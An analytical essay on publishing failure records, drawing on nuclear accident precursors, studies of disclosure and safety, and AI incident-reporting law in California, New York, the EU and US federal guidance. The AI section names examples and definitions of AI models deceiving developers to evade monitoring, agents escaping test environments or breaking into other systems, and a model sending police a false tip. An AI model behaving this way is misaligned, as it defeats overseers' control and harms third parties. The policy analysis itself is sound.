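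The concealment continued after the disaster. In August 1986, Soviet delegates told experts in Vienna that the operators had broken many rules in an extremely unlikely combination. They did not mention the control rods, and INSAG found their account plausible. Some analysts abroad then tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures. They had difficulty getting a large enough power surge from steam alone, so they proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. INSAG eventually withdrew several of its accusations against the operators, although it still condemned them for changing the test on the spot.

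Outsiders working from incomplete data identified within about a year a flaw that insiders had known about for more than two years and left in place. This is the best evidence in the Chernobyl case for letting outsiders read failure records. However, they were looking because a reactor had exploded, and it is much less certain that anyone abroad would have studied a technical note about control rods in 1984.

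The Soviet authorities announced their main corrections less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident, which suggests that the designers already knew how to fix the reactor. They required a margin of at least 30 control rods and put extra absorbers in the core. Soviet officials later told INSAG that they had replaced the rods with a design that left no water column beneath them, shortened full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and installed a separate fast system that acted in under 2.5 seconds. They also set a minimum power of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

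### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The warning before Three Mile Island was not a state secret, and it still failed to reach the operators.

The water in a pressurised-water reactor can be hotter than 500°F (260°C), and only high pressure keeps it from boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares the arrangement to a pressure cooker. The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high and should close when it falls.

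Operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole circuit had enough water. But if the relief valve sticks open, the level can be badly misleading. Steam escapes, pressure falls, and water elsewhere in the circuit starts to boil. The new steam pushes water up into the tank, so the gauge rises while the reactor is losing water. An operator who trusts the gauge will turn down the emergency pumps when the core most needs them.

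On 24 September 1977, a valve closed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and cut off the water supply to one steam generator. The protection system then cut off the other, according to an official in an NRC transcript. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island later found that the operators saw the water level rising and interfered with the emergency injection. After about 20 minutes, they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and there were no serious consequences.

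Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's, Babcock & Wilcox. On 28 March 1979, as at Davis-Besse in 1977, the reactor lost its water supply, its relief valve stuck open, and its operators cut back the emergency injection. But this reactor had been running close to full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the crew.

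Both the manufacturer and the NRC had investigated the event at Davis-Besse. Some of the manufacturer's engineers understood what it meant, but they were not responsible for the operators' instructions. Devanney's *A Little Background* recounts that one of them, Joe Kelly, suggested in a memo of 1 November 1977 that the company tell its customers. The department in charge of training and procedures dismissed the suggestion, and one of its staff replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. He warned that the operators had mistaken a high water level for recovery, and that full injection had to continue until it could make up for the reactor's heat.

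Devanney's account is second-hand and relies partly on Derivan's, but the President's Commission supports its main point. The Commission found that the manufacturer and the NRC had both disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. Thirteen months passed between Dunn's memo and the accident.

Supporters of publication could answer that the most useful records, Kelly's and Dunn's memos, were not public, although an outsider might have learned that a valve had stuck in Ohio. Publishing the memos might have alerted someone at Three Mile Island or embarrassed the manufacturer into acting, which is a fair argument for publishing analyses as well as accounts of events. But the NRC did not need publication to see the danger. It had investigated the event and could have written to every plant with a similar reactor.

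The Three Mile Island accident led to better operator training and emergency procedures, the creation of INPO, and a new NRC office that looked for patterns in operating reports. These lessons were available worldwide, but the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG's report that the Soviet Union had not acted on them before Chernobyl. He singled out the need to study operating experience systematically, train operators better and design controls around the people who use them.

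### Japan's slipping control rods

In a boiling-water reactor, the control rods enter from below, so a rod that slips can drop out of the core. Water pressure moves the rods, and a worker who operates the valves in the wrong order during maintenance can accidentally push several out. If those rods are close enough together, the reactor can return to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, while the staff believe they have shut it down.

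Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3 probably went critical by accident on 2 November 1978, when five of its 137 control rods slipped during an inspection. The reactor may have stayed critical for seven and a half hours. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not disclose this until March 2007. According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents*, the company's investigation with the manufacturer Toshiba also found slipped rods at two other Fukushima Daiichi reactors, in 1979 and 1980.

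On 18 June 1999, workers at Hokuriku Electric's Shika Unit 1 made a similar mistake. Three of 89 rods slipped, and the reactor was critical for 15 minutes. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. The law required Hokuriku to report the event, but the company did not do so for almost eight years. According to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*, one of the company's officials called this a "cover up". Two other companies, Chubu and Tohoku, then admitted that rods had slipped at their reactors 8 and 11 years before the Shika event. Those rods were too far apart to start a reaction.

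After rods slipped at one of its Fukushima Daini reactors in 1993, TEPCO revised its operating procedure but did not tell other plants about the event or the revision, according to Japan Press Weekly (2007). The left-leaning news service concluded that sharing the information could have prevented the accident at Shika. This is plausible because the mistake was specific and TEPCO had already written a remedy, though Hokuriku might not have adopted it. In 2000, rods slipped at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, so the remedy may not have worked or may not have spread even within the company.

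These failures came to light almost by accident. In 2002 TEPCO's president had lost his job in a scandal over falsified inspection records at the company's reactors, but the rod slips stayed hidden. In November 2006 the government discovered that power companies had mishandled data from hydroelectric dams, and it told the operators of all types of power plant to search their records for past misconduct, an order described in World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007). TEPCO then admitted that it had failed to report some emergency shutdowns, which put pressure on its competitors to confess too, according to *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*, an account by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC.

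The regulator shut Shika Unit 1 for inspection and told other companies to guard against similar accidents. The same year, IAEA reviewers commended Japan for changing its laws in response to earlier incidents. But the regulator remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

A tsunami, not the rods, caused the Fukushima accident. It too had a precursor that the industry knew about, a 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France, which showed how water from outside could threaten a reactor. Blandford and May write that people had also foreseen the possibility of a large tsunami at Fukushima but disregarded it. They found that the nuclear industry was more likely to adopt lessons that also made plants run more efficiently, such as standard procedures, than those that required immediate spending against an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences.

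### Where each warning stopped

The warnings failed at different steps of the three-factor model.

| Warning | Who knew | Where it stopped | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1975 | The weapons ministry and the reactor's designers | At the boundary with the Energy Ministry | Reaching those who needed it |
| RBMK rod tests, 1983 | The designers, their scientific advisers and, by 1984, all RBMK plants | Before anyone changed the rods or the procedures | Action |
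| Davis-Besse, 1977 | The plant, the manufacturer and the NRC | Before anyone sent new instructions to other plants | Reaching those who needed it |
| Japanese rod slips, 1978–1993 | The companies that ran the reactors | Inside the companies | Reporting |

Concealment clearly kept people from learning from earlier failures in the Soviet Union and Japan. A Chernobyl engineer was in the control room during the relevant events but could not read the log. In the American case and after the Soviet tests of 1983, people with the power to act had access to the information but still did not make the change. Publication could have overcome the concealment. Getting people to act on the information would have required someone whose job was to turn reports into instructions and check that plants followed them.

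Confidential sharing might have been enough to spread the warning from Davis-Besse, if an organisation like INPO had existed to send Dunn's analysis to other plants. It would have done less in Japan, where TEPCO did not warn other plants about the 1993 slip even though WANO, which operators founded after Chernobyl, was already running. A company that hides an event from its regulator may not trust its competitors with it either. For such a company, inspections and penalties for concealment probably matter more than a promise of confidentiality.

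With only three histories, the comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of other causes. The Soviet Union also had a weak regulator and put plant staff under heavy pressure to produce electricity. According to Yusov and colleagues, the crew at Leningrad broke the rules partly because they feared losing their bonuses and wanted to make up for lost output. An open archive would not have removed that pressure.

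Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators searched for Kelly's memo because a reactor had melted. Nobody has counted how many other memos the company's engineers wrote in those years about dangers that never materialised, so it is hard to know how unusual this one looked to the people who dismissed it.

Blandford and May note that reviews of accidents tend to concentrate on failures and neglect successes. This also biases the comparison between open and secret systems. In an open system, a researcher can at least search for events that led to a correction and were never repeated. The changes that Soviet designers made after Leningrad may have prevented other accidents before 1986, but nobody can count them because the inquiry's file is closed.

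## What studies measure about disclosure and safety

Accident histories show that concealment can stop a warning, but not how much safer an industry becomes when it publishes its failures. Measuring this requires failures common enough to count, so most of the evidence comes from mines, factories, hospitals, airlines and data security. The evidence is strongest on whether organisations act, the last factor in the three-factor model, and weakest on how many events people report, the first factor. The case for confidential sharing nevertheless depends most on that first factor.

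### Fear, anonymity and legal protection

Most of the evidence on reporting comes from asking people why they don't report. Wei and Heim cite several studies in which people said a main reason was fear of being identified and of the consequences. Individuals and companies also commonly mention legal uncertainty and liability.

Staff worried about reprisals even under anonymous reporting systems, according to the researchers whose survey found that 72 percent of physicians would be more likely to report with legal protection. This is understandable on a small ward, where colleagues may recognise the event from the description. People also become warier of their own employer's reporting system if the government makes the employer pass reports on with names attached.

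Protecting people who report failures may affect which events they report as well as how many. Wei and Heim, citing a 2021 study by Sieberichs and Kluge, write that people report a different mix of events when they lack confidentiality. Companies that expect a lawsuit sometimes choose to write less down, so some records may never exist.

This evidence does not show how many more reports a promise of protection brings in. The surveys have no comparison group, and aviation's move from the FAA's programme to NASA's changed who received the reports as well as the protection. A better study would follow hospitals or airlines that introduced protection at different times and independently count the events staff could have reported.

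Independent counts are easiest to get for events that carry little blame. For example, an estimated 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, and these collisions are usually nobody's fault. Collecting reports from more than one group also helped, since air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent. A pilot who misread a clearance has more to lose by reporting, so the wildlife figure is weak evidence of how often pilots report such errors.

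Hospital findings may not carry over to aviation. The National Academy of Engineering points out that preventable deaths in health care happen one patient at a time, usually without press coverage, while an air crash kills many people at once and may kill the crew. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report hazards, one that doctors and nurses mostly lack.

No study cited here measures the gap in reporting rates between public and confidential systems that the first section's invented example assumed.

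### Why report counts cannot measure safety

It is tempting to judge a reporting system by the number of reports it receives, or to treat a fall in reports as a fall in danger. Both are mistakes, because the count combines two quantities:

*reports = events × share reported*

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors in a year and staff report 10 percent of them. The next year, clearer labels reduce the errors to 800, and a new promise of immunity raises the share reported to 20 percent. The hospital now receives 160 reports instead of 100, a 60 percent increase, even though errors fell by 20 percent. A journalist who saw only the reports would conclude that the hospital had become more dangerous.

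The share of near misses that staff report can be very low. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of the reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five for each one that did. If the hospital had 300 near misses for every harmful event, the upper estimate mentioned earlier, and staff reported every harmful event, they would have reported only one or two of every hundred near misses. This is a rough indication at best, because the figures come from different settings and use different definitions.

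Legal reporting requirements also affect the number of reports. By one estimate, manufacturers submit 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's main database because the law requires it. If the NRC drops some of its triggers for telephone notification, it will receive fewer calls even if no reactor has become safer.

Researchers can divide the number of events by the amount of activity, such as flights or hours worked, which at least stops an industry from looking more dangerous just because it is growing. They can also choose outcomes that are hard to hide. Workers may conceal a minor injury if their bonus depends on a clean record, but a death or a week's absence is much harder to conceal.

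### Learning from one's own accidents and other people's

Publishing failure records helps organisations learn about safety only if they can learn from others' failures. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, came close to testing this with accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They analysed 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year, and controlled for size, age, profitability and other differences.

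Airlines with more accidents and incidents in the previous three years had somewhat lower rates afterwards. But the variety of causes mattered more than the number of events. To measure variety, Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and calculated

*H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

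The average airline had about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within past events was associated with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, compared with about 0.2 fewer for the same increase in the number of past events.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. Within a year, a pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost oil in flight. The airline looked at the accidents together, rather than blaming the pilot and the mechanics separately, and found that both had been trying to save time in a company that prized on-time departures. A bare list of accidents would not have shown this, so a published record must explain causes well for readers to learn much from it.

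The evidence on learning from others is weaker. Airlines that flew many types of aircraft had fewer accidents and incidents as the whole industry gained experience, but airlines with simpler fleets did not. Haunschild and Sullivan conclude that the first group learned from other airlines' experience. However, they measured industry experience by the total distance all airlines had flown, which rises every year along with improvements in aircraft, training and regulation. The result could therefore reflect those improvements rather than lessons from competitors' crashes. All the airlines were also allowed to read the same records, so the study does not compare open records with closed ones.

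Some airlines do not act on what other airlines know. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made those changes.

Space launches offer another test, because a failed launch is hard to conceal. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons longer. This supports safety-critical industries' efforts to investigate failures, but it is weaker evidence for publishing the full investigation, since competitors would have known about most of the failures anyway.

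Lessons may spread more easily within a company. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces, chose some of its targets at random between 2001 and 2010. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* compares sites whose sister workplaces (others in the same company) were chosen for inspection with sites whose sister workplaces were eligible but not chosen. One extra inspection reduced injuries serious enough to cause days off work by 2.2 percent at the company's other sites over the next four years. Random selection makes this unusually good evidence of an effect, but the reason for the effect is unclear. Managers may have passed on the inspector's findings, or they may have expected to be inspected next.

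### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

OSHA also provides some of the best evidence on publicity. In 2009 it adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a large fine. The cut-off was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment, in what economists call a regression discontinuity design. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the second fine. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so employers could not aim for a fine just below it.

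In a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector, which were likely to see the coverage. Johnson reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at later inspections within five kilometres, a fall of 73 percent. Serious accidents also became less frequent. The accident finding matters because OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, which is fewer than one percent of workplaces in a year, while a death or several hospital admissions can trigger an inspection anywhere. For comparison, an earlier study had found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent.

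The best-known result is that one press release prevents as many violations as 210 inspections. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, although the estimate for nearby workplaces was 73 percent in both versions. The 210 figure includes workplaces much further away. According to Johnson's 2022 slides for *Regulation by Shaming*, peers within 50 kilometres improved about 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The total therefore depends heavily on how far the effect spreads and how many workplaces lie within that distance, which makes it less certain than the basic finding that press releases prevent violations.

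Employers could, in principle, learn about hazards from a press release about another company. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in April 2009, the local newspaper reported that the plant had no standard guardrails and used flexible cords instead of fixed wiring. Another plant manager could have read the story and checked their own plant for the same problems.

But Johnson's evidence points mainly to deterrence. In the draft, employers improved only in places where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. Local union strength should have made little difference if managers were only learning about guardrails. Workers with more bargaining power could use the publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers may also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy recounts that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised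 its violations, which would have given other suppliers good reason to avoid violations of their own.

Publicity may now be less effective. The later slides show larger improvements where local newspapers were strong, and the American Economic Association warns in its account of the research that the decline of unions and local news could weaken the policy. The results also concern large fines, so they do not show what would happen if OSHA publicised every minor violation, which readers might soon ignore.

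### Mine records that were already public

The US mine safety regulator has published inspection results and injuries for individual mines on its website since 2000. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, to include serious safety citations in their financial reports. This information was already public, but readers had to know where to find it.

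*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), a draft of an article published the following year, examines what happened when mine owners had to include already public safety records in their financial reports. It compares 2,726 mines covered by the requirement with 23,533 that were not, before and after it took effect. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at the covered mines, and injuries that caused at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death fell by about 13 percent. That is about one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

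Christensen and colleagues found little sign that serious citations fell because inspectors went easier on companies whose citations would now reach investors. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations, which companies did not have to report to investors, should have increased, but they also fell. The drop in serious injuries is further evidence that working conditions improved.

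Registered companies may have responded differently to the disaster itself, because they are often listed on stock markets and may face more public pressure than private owners. However, the two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to all mines. These similarities make a different cause less likely but cannot rule one out.

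Although the records were already online, investors could not easily use them. The regulator's website might list an obscure subsidiary as a mine's owner, so an investor would have had to find and add up the records of every mine the parent company owned. The new law required the company to compile these totals and its senior managers to sign off on them. It also required a separate filing within four business days when an inspector found an imminent danger. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4 percent after these filings, and by 2 percent after a company's first. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The price evidence is weak because the average fall was only marginally significant, but it fits the idea that managers wanted to avoid embarrassment and angry investors.

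This result again concerns deterrence, because the filings list violations and penalties but do not explain how another company could prevent similar violations. It also shows that records can be public to different degrees. A regulator that already posts thousands of reports may improve safety more by publishing a readable summary under each operator's name than by posting more documents.

Safety improved, but coal output per hour worked fell by about 7 percent at the affected mines relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this added labour costs equal to about 0.9 percent of revenue. They do not decide whether the safety gain was worth the cost.

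### Who hears about a data breach

When thieves steal customer data from a company, the company has a reason to keep quiet. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a law requiring companies to tell the people affected, but the laws differ in which breaches they cover and whom else companies must tell.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used these differences to estimate how each provision affected identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" state, a weighted average of several states that had not adopted it, which closely followed the adopting state's earlier trend. The estimated effect is the gap between the real and synthetic states after adoption.

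| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Notice when thieves could unlock encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

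Wei and Heim quote slightly larger reductions from Kesari's work, 10.1 percent for notice to regulators and 13.1 percent for closing the encryption loophole. They suggest that mandatory reporting may deter unsafe practices. Kesari instead favours the explanation that prompt notice helps consumers and credit agencies limit the damage, for example by freezing credit. In that case, notice would help victims but would not make breaches less likely, and companies may be losing just as much data as before.

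The result for low-risk breaches counts against the view that more disclosure is always better. Kesari suggests that an exemption may encourage companies to investigate their breaches carefully, because they have to justify using it. Alternatively, consumers who receive more notices may become more likely to report identity theft, although Kesari finds little support for this elsewhere in the data. The explanation is uncertain because the figures count complaints rather than thefts. About half the state attorneys general also submit complaints directly to the database, which probably makes identity theft look more common in their states.

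Kesari's result for the basic duty is close to an earlier estimate of about 6 percent by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, but Greenwood and Vaaler found no effect on either breaches or identity-theft reports. Sullivan and Maniff (2016), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, agreed that notifying regulators helps, but they linked encryption rules and notification deadlines to more identity theft. They compared states' provisions with their theft rates, which is a weaker way to establish cause. But Kesari's table gives no margins of error, and the safest conclusion is that notifying a regulator probably helps, while the ranking of the other provisions is uncertain.

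### Software flaws and repair times

Data breach laws concern events that have already happened. Publishing a software flaw is closer to the secrecy problem in nuclear weapons, because an attacker can use the description until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies repaired software flaws before and after public disclosure. It found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. The companies already knew about the flaws, so disclosure gave them a reason to hurry rather than new information.

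Researchers may be quicker to publish flaws that companies could soon fix, which limits the comparison. Repair time also doesn't measure how many attackers used the published description before the repair. Software companies can send customers a repair over the internet, so the result may not apply to systems that take years to upgrade, such as missile warning.

### When published results change who gets treated

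Publicity can also lead people to improve their record without improving safety. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

*Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. It found that doctors and hospitals became more selective about whom they operated on. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to their needs, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients.

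The study covers only the early years of these report cards, and hospitals may have adapted since. It also concerns league tables, not detailed accounts of individual failures. A reader can learn from an account of a surgical error without knowing the surgeon's ranking. Still, the problem is not limited to medicine. If a regulator ranked nuclear plants by the number of faults they reported, an operator could improve its ranking by doing fewer tests, much as a hospital could by turning away sick patients.

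### What the results leave untested

The most convincing studies, those of OSHA's press releases and the mine records, show deterrence, as does the work on software repairs. Only the airline and space-launch studies are mainly about learning, and neither compares organisations that could read others' failure records with those that could not. The first section's model ignores deterrence, so it probably understates the benefits of publication where an employer already knows how to fix a problem. It may be more accurate where nobody yet understands the problem, as at Byron.

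None of these studies directly tests disclosure in an industry where a single accident could be catastrophic, such as nuclear power, because the events are too rare. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that 1.2 costly nuclear events occur a year. Suppose a disclosure rule cut that rate by 13 percent, the same as the fall in mine injuries, to about 1.04. If events occur independently, researchers would need roughly 700 years of data before the rule and another 700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance.

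Researchers could study near misses instead, but they would have to account for changes in reporting unless instruments record the events. For example, if the FAA publishes the database of close encounters that the NTSB has asked for, researchers could compare the number of encounters before and after publication.

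## Who receives AI incident reports and who may read them

When a US nuclear reactor has a reportable failure, its operator knows which agency to call, and the public can usually read the notification by the next business day. An AI company has no single place to report. It may have a legal duty to tell a state emergency office or a European authority, and federal agencies also want reports. If a draft industry plan goes ahead, the company will also be able to tell other companies in confidence. The public will see very little of what AI companies report through these channels.

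The workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish formal incident reporting from information sharing. A company reports a qualifying incident to a designated government body, but it shares information continually with other developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that all can learn. Similarly, US nuclear plants report incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and share lessons through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body.

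### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the legal threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

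Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.)
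- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

An analysis for the California State Assembly summarises catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must also come about in certain ways, one of which is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

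Except for deception, all of these require actual harm. A thief could copy a company's best model, and the company would not have to report the theft until someone got hurt. An AI agent, a model that can act by itself, could break into another company's computers without triggering the rule on loss of control if nobody was injured. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this requirement a high bar.

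The deception rule is the only one that covers something like a near miss, and it depends on the developer's judgement. A nuclear operator can easily tell whether a reactor has tripped or a diesel generator has started, but an AI developer has to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the developer decides the rule does not apply, the state may never learn about the behaviour.

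### Deadlines and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police instead of Cal OES.

Under the legal text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an AI developer's report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report need not give the cause or any corrective action, both of which Exelon had to give after the insulator broke at Byron. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to.

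Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that the law does not define "discover". The 15 days could start when a monitoring program raises an alarm, when an engineer reads it, or when the company concludes that the event meets the definition. The deadline also does not limit how long a company takes to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company detected it in late September.

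The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. Private citizens cannot sue a company for failing to comply.

Both developers and members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, but it only has to review developers' reports. The law protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose catastrophic risks, and it requires an anonymous channel inside the company for raising them. In February 2026 Cal OES still had no reporting system and listed only contact details. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* now links to a portal where developers and the public can report confidentially.

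### What Californians can read

California exempts the incident reports from its public-records law. The exemption also covers reports from employees and large developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which the developers normally send to Cal OES every three months.

Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Other AI developers are not listed as recipients, even though they may be training similar models with similar safeguards and have the most practical use for the information.

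From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

This summary may be of little use for safety learning. NASA can hide an airport's name because the United States has thousands of airports, but only a few companies train frontier models. A description detailed enough to help another developer could reveal which company it came from. If Cal OES receives only a handful of reports, it may have to choose between publishing details that identify a company and publishing little more than a total.

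Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies check their claims. Only the government can check incidents, because outsiders can read a company's framework but not the incident reports it sends to the state.

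A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chose the federal standard would violate California law by breaking it, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer. But the federal standard need not require a report to California, so the state could stop receiving its own copy of the record.

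The definition of a reportable incident may also change. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and that the resulting recommendations of 18 November would expand reporting.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The change lets a company apply one definition in both states, but that definition has gaps. For example, neither state counts a theft of model weights that hurts nobody as a critical safety incident. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

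The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The company that supplies the system must report to a national market surveillance authority within two days for a serious infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Authorities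 must protect confidential information they receive under the Act, including trade secrets.

The European definition covers many more kinds of harm than California's. A recruitment system that illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could be a serious incident in Europe but would be far below California's threshold. Sidhu and colleagues point out, however, that the European definition leaves out near misses. A model that deceived its developer and was caught in time might be reportable in California without being a serious incident in Europe.

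### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because the Trump administration has adopted that as its official term.

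NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or preserve human oversight. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. An agent could cause one by moving money without permission, contacting outsiders or operating physical equipment.

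In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. An incident is both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system on its own initiative.

Under the federal definition, a control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is a stricter use of "near miss" than in aviation or nuclear power, where the test is whether harm occurred. An agent that escapes its test environment has already caused a control incident if its actions were significant, even if it harms nobody. A near miss might be an agent that tried to escape but was blocked.

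The document lets companies set their own severity criteria and lists a common severity score as future work. Until one exists, two companies could classify the same behaviour differently, so a count of control incidents would partly measure how strict each company was.

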